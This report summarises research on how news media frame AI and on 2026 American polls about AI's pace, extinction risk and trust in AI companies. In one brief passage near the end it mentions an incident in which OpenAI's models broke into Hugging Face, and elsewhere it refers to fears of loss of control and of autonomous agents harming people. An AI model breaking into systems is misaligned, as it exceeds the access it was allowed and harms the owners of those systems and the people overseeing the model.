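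*Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) found that Chilean news sites also presented AI as inevitable, but in a more positive tone. The study covered 1,466 articles with AI in the headline, published on six news sites up to October 2024. Software sorted the articles into topics by the words that tended to appear together, then counted words associated with eight emotions. Before ChatGPT's release, writers combined interest in what AI could do with worries about jobs, governance and human identity. Afterwards they wrote more about universities and cultural organisations using AI, mostly in positive terms, and global corporations became less prominent.

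In this respect, Chile moved in the opposite direction from richer countries. Bucchi and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that positive sentiment declined and perceptions of risk increased in the Global North after ChatGPT's release. A finding about "the media" after 2022 may therefore hold only for the countries studied.

### How often the news mentions extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count of the AI dangers that journalists write about. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then identified the articles that reported harms or risks from AI and summarised each harm or risk in a sentence, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

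Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 1,060 summaries by hand. They classed 38 of them, or 3.58%, as existential risk, which in this study included extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI that works against human interests. This is a share of individual harms, not of AI news stories. Another 97 summaries did not describe a harm, and excluding them raises the figure to 3.9%.

GPT-4o sorted the remaining summaries, and by its count 7.24% of the 16,312 articles about harms mentioned an existential risk. This is higher than existential risk's share of all harms because an average article contained about three harms and needed only one existential risk to qualify. The articles that mentioned an existential risk were about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles.

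The 7.24% is probably somewhat too high. On the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o identified 95% of the existential risks, but a quarter of the summaries it put in that category did not belong there. The instructions printed in the paper also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the wording from the category above. GPT-4o must have relied on the category's name, since classifications based on that definition could hardly have matched the researchers' so often.

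Even the higher figure is well below those for several present harms. Economic risks appeared in 25.3% of the articles about harms, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.86%. These totals give little support to the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, at least for discrimination. But they do not show what journalists would have written about without the talk of extinction, and an average over almost three years can hide a few days in 2023 when extinction was on the front pages.

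The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and missing pages, so their sample probably under-represents subscription newspapers like the three that Vicsek and colleagues studied. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at politics in 12,385 articles from six countries over the same months. It uses a different list of risks, with one category for AI safety, failures and limitations. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles fell into that category. This figure combines articles in right-leaning outlets about AI that might annihilate humankind with articles in left-leaning outlets about systems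 that were unreliable or had weak safeguards.

### Why the results conflict

In May 2024, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, summarised the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about what AI can do "at face value". Besides the British work, he cited a Canadian study that found "very few critical voices" in established media, and Saba Rebecca Brause and others' review of 30 studies, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

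Nielsen co-wrote the two Oxford studies, so his summary is not an independent check on them. He acknowledged that most of the evidence predates the boom in generative AI. He also reported the opposite complaint from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about an "AI panic" in which journalists lead with claims about extinction and divert attention from current problems.

Much of the conflict comes from assuming that industry-led coverage must be favourable. A reporter can write about a company's announcement, quote mainly its staff and still be critical. Vicsek and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the articles in their sample cited someone from a company or business, yet the coverage as a whole was cautious.

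The findings also depend on the choice of outlets. A study of the Wall Street Journal alone would have found that journalists favour AI, while the Washington Post alone would have suggested the opposite. The three papers are also unusually well staffed, so their reporters are more likely to have time to question a company than reporters at a website with traffic targets.

Headlines can give a different impression from the articles themselves. According to Nielsen, early research found British headlines about generative AI "oscillating" between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) bases its index of "AI anxiety" solely on 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers. Editors write headlines to attract readers and often leave out qualifications, so studies of headlines will probably find more extreme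 promises and warnings than studies of full articles.

Vicsek and colleagues point out that so much has appeared about AI since ChatGPT that most researchers analyse only headlines or parts of articles. This makes it harder to compare coverage over time. Some of these later studies find more emphasis on risk than before, while another finds that positive coverage still dominates. If the later coverage looks more dramatic, one reason could be that fewer studies analyse full articles.

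None of these studies directly measures how often journalists repeat company claims. Researchers would need to compare announcements with the resulting articles, list the claims that reappear, and check whether the reporter tested them or asked anyone outside the company. Counts of quotations and positive words are only indirect evidence. They support the limited conclusion that companies supply many of the topics and quoted speakers in AI news, while journalists at leading newspapers often add their own doubts.

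The studies also support it only up to a certain date. *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, by Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, covers the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. None of the other studies described here extends beyond October 2024, so none covers the Stargate launch, Claude Mythos Preview, Jacob Coxon's resignation or Anthropic's prospectus. The older findings may not apply to these events, since the companies have become much larger and more of their claims about AI's abilities have proved correct.

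### Journalists' criticism of their own coverage

The criticism from 2025 and 2026 comes from people who write about AI or study those who do. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven made one of the most sweeping attacks in a 2025 essay, arguing that AGI had become a conspiracy theory. The comparison fits the vaguest promises better than forecasts with dates, some of which have come true.

Felix Simon studies AI and the news at Oxford. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, he said that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, even when they recognise how important the technology is. He thought they paid too much attention to big model releases and too little to the effects AI was already having. In 2023 he had described a cycle in which a new technology raises wild expectations, the media tell utopian and dystopian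 stories about it, and more careful reporting follows months later.

Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told the same outlet that journalists seldom follow up on whether a product worked or whether people adopted it, because by then there is another product to write about. She blamed the economics of news more than the reporters, because newsrooms have little money for slow work and a story that is even a day late can lose its value.

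Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, partly defended his colleagues. He agreed that they swarm around the same stories, a habit he associated with Twitter. But some of the most prominent people in AI have told the public that their products will put most people out of work, and Warzel thought reporters had a duty to ask about such statements. An editor who dismissed them as marketing would be hiding something readers might want to act on.

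Warzel also wanted the press to focus on what AI can do now instead of hypothetical futures. The three American newspapers had largely done this in the year before ChatGPT, when 90% of their articles focused on the present. Porto's proposal would be more useful for judging company claims, because it would let reporters cover a forecast when a company makes it and check it when the date arrives. Reporters often cannot test a new model, or even use it, on launch day. A year later they can find out whether customers kept paying for it, whether outside researchers confirmed its test scores, and how many of the promised data centres are running.

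## What the public believes about the stakes

In September 2026, in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, most American adults told pollsters that AI was developing too fast and that they worried it could threaten human survival. Most also distrusted the leaders of AI companies, although about half thought the leaders' warnings were sincere. The size of each majority depends on the question's wording and the answers offered.

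### The pace of development

The polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose the only other option, "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

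Seven months earlier, 63% had given the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Only 2% told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly, but 16% were not sure. AP-NORC recorded almost nobody without an opinion, so some of its 8% may have had no firm view. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in both polls, even though the September warnings came between them.

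Democrats and Republicans were further apart in AP-NORC's poll than in an earlier one by YouGov (2026). YouGov's poll, from 29 May to 1 June, found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. President Trump called the fears a hoax ten days before AP-NORC began its interviews, which might have changed some Republicans' minds. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two pollsters use different panels and wording, and YouGov had found 71% of all Americans saying "too fast" in early May.

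About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Support for stopping development falls when people can choose to slow it down instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. It found that 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's pollster asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Some of that 48% would probably have preferred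 a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

### Rating the danger and ranking it

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction vary even more. In the Politico poll, conducted online on 13–15 September, Public First asked 2,064 adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, from 29 May to 3 June. In March, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without specifying which technology might cause it (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*).

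| Poll | What people had to judge or choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov, March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
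| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which is more worrying, harm by autonomous AI agents or by people using AI | 33% agents, 52% people |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June | The two most important issues | 6% included AI |

Quinnipiac's wording is easy to agree with. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and nearly half of the 73% chose that milder answer. Politico's scale is also hard to convert into a probability. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade might count as a moderate risk to one person and a significant one to another. The 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" were far more pessimistic than Hubinger.

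Headline writers made the results sound more alarming. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described people who told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned" as fearful. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) relied on the Politico poll, in which only 37% thought the risk was more than moderate.

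Ranking produces much lower figures because each person has only a few choices. Jain's "don't care" goes too far, since a voter who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care about extinction. But Jain also reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI, so most of the 6% who gave AI priority must have had other reasons.

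In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, roughly twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, by RealClearPolling, reports that when another Politico poll asked for people's biggest concern, 29% said electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

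A forced choice has a similar effect. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between autonomous agents and people using AI to do harm, only a third chose autonomous agents. Many people evidently worry about both, and a politician could cite either figure accurately.

### Whether people believe the companies

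Quinnipiac also asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot and 21% had some, while 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. Americans seem to trust the technology about as little. In a spring poll of 1,099 adult citizens by YouGov (2026), 23% said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

Americans are no more confident in the companies that use AI. Only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

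In the Politico poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Public First did the interviews within a week of Coxon's resignation, when many people had just heard about an employee who had given up shares to issue a warning. That news might have affected the results.

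The low trust that Quinnipiac found is compatible with believing that the leaders are sincere. A person can think that Dario Amodei honestly fears extinction and still not trust him to prevent it, or can object to his building the technology for that very reason. In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so they apparently did not want to rely on the leaders' good intentions.

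Many people know little about the leaders of AI companies. In January, Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a poll that asked 1,801 people for their "overall opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman". Of those polled, 26% viewed him favourably, 30% viewed him unfavourably and 44% had no opinion, compared with 18% who had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg. Altman had by then been describing the future of humanity in public for a decade, so his announcements had made a limited impression on much of the country.

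None of these polls included a question about whether AGI is near. The closest is YouGov's recurring question about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, which Our World in Data (2026) tracks. People would answer yes whether they expect that next year or in 2150. The polls also don't show whether people think AI will matter as much as the companies say. Demis Hassabis has compared AGI to ten Industrial Revolutions, and Anthropic ranks AI above electricity in its prospectus, but pollsters usually ask whether AI's effects will be good or bad, not how large they will be.

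Nearly eight in ten Americans told Bentley and Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected an increase. In the March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. These answers suggest that most people expect a substantial change, though one far short of Altman's space colonies or the end of most disease.

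### Harm and benefit

Americans tend to give more negative than positive answers when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad, but the size of the gap depends on the wording. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's impact on society today was negative and 10% positive, while most called it mixed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected negative effects on the United States over the next decade and 17% expected positive ones.

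Americans are also less pessimistic about AI's impact on themselves than about its impact on society. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

American opinion may be a poor guide to the rest of the world. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, found some evidence that Britons and Americans were more concerned than optimistic, but cautioned against generalising.

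### How people reach their views

Polls seldom record the reasoning behind people's answers. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied such reasoning through 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. They looked for frames, the mental schemes that people use to interpret events and decide what to do. This is a slightly broader sense of the term than Entman's.

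The researchers found that people have to keep up with fast-moving news, talk about AI with colleagues and family who understand it differently, decide who is responsible for its effects, and make trade-offs between goals. Frames make these tasks manageable. The researchers sorted the frames into three debates. The first is about method, and whether developers program AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as systems grow. The second is about mind, and whether AI is a passive tool or something more like a person. The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

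Disagreement over whether AI has a mind could explain some of the answers to Quinnipiac's forced-choice question. People who see AI as a tool will hold its users responsible for any harm, while those who see it as a mind with its own aims have more reason to fear autonomous agents. Views about how AI is built may matter too, because Hubinger's claim that nobody yet has a plan for controlling superintelligence is easier to believe if abilities emerge during training without anyone designing them.

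Applying this to the polls is speculative, because the interviewees worked in AI and may reason differently from a truck driver or a teacher. Anthis and colleagues also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to familiar frames. Hubinger held such a position, thinking that present models posed little risk but future ones might kill everyone. People cannot make that distinction in a poll that asks only about "AI".

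### How executives explain the hostility

Some executives blame the industry's own warnings. In a 6,500-word essay about the benefits of AI, Zuckerberg called it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom" and promised that everyone could share in the coming abundance. Wilkins took the remark as a likely jab at Amodei and rejected the executives' view that the public merely lacks trust in AI. He thinks people are angry because AI makes their lives worse while a few powerful corporations benefit, and because data centres are nearly impossible to live beside. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, also blamed the industry for its reputation.

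The polls fit Wilkins's view better than Zuckerberg's. In the Politico data that RealClearPolling cites, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. OpenAI's pledge to pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades might affect those bills, but a more optimistic essay would not.

Zuckerberg may still be partly right, since people who believe the warnings have a reason to dislike the industry. But he is a poor choice to deliver the reassurance, because 49% of respondents in the Tech Oversight Project's poll viewed him unfavourably and 34% favourably. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, focused on results, saying that the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI".

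### Why polls cannot show what the announcements did

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the longest series of comparable figures. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the pause letter and the extinction statement followed within seven months, so an annual survey cannot separate the warnings' effect from ChatGPT's.

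The share stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to June 2026. During that time, Altman and Amodei published their essays, OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. If these announcements affected the share, something else must have offset the effect.

A stable total can hide opposite movements, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same announcements, so the difference suggests that politics affected how people took the warnings, perhaps because Trump had made AI part of his economic programme.

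People who use AI also tend to think better of it. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), 62% of those who had seen others use AI but never tried it expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. Use may make people more favourable, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, after two years of improvement.

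Many people's fears don't depend on what chief executives say. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on I-35 day and night. His main worry was losing his job. Others may have reacted to incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which would have been alarming even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction.

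The announcements may still have had an effect. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read a few headlines about existential risk and found that the headlines can raise concern slightly, at least for a short time. In ordinary life, people who follow AI news already differ from those who don't, so pollsters could learn more by interviewing the same people shortly before and after a scheduled event, such as the publication of OpenAI's prospectus, and checking whether those who heard about it changed their answers more than those who didn't.
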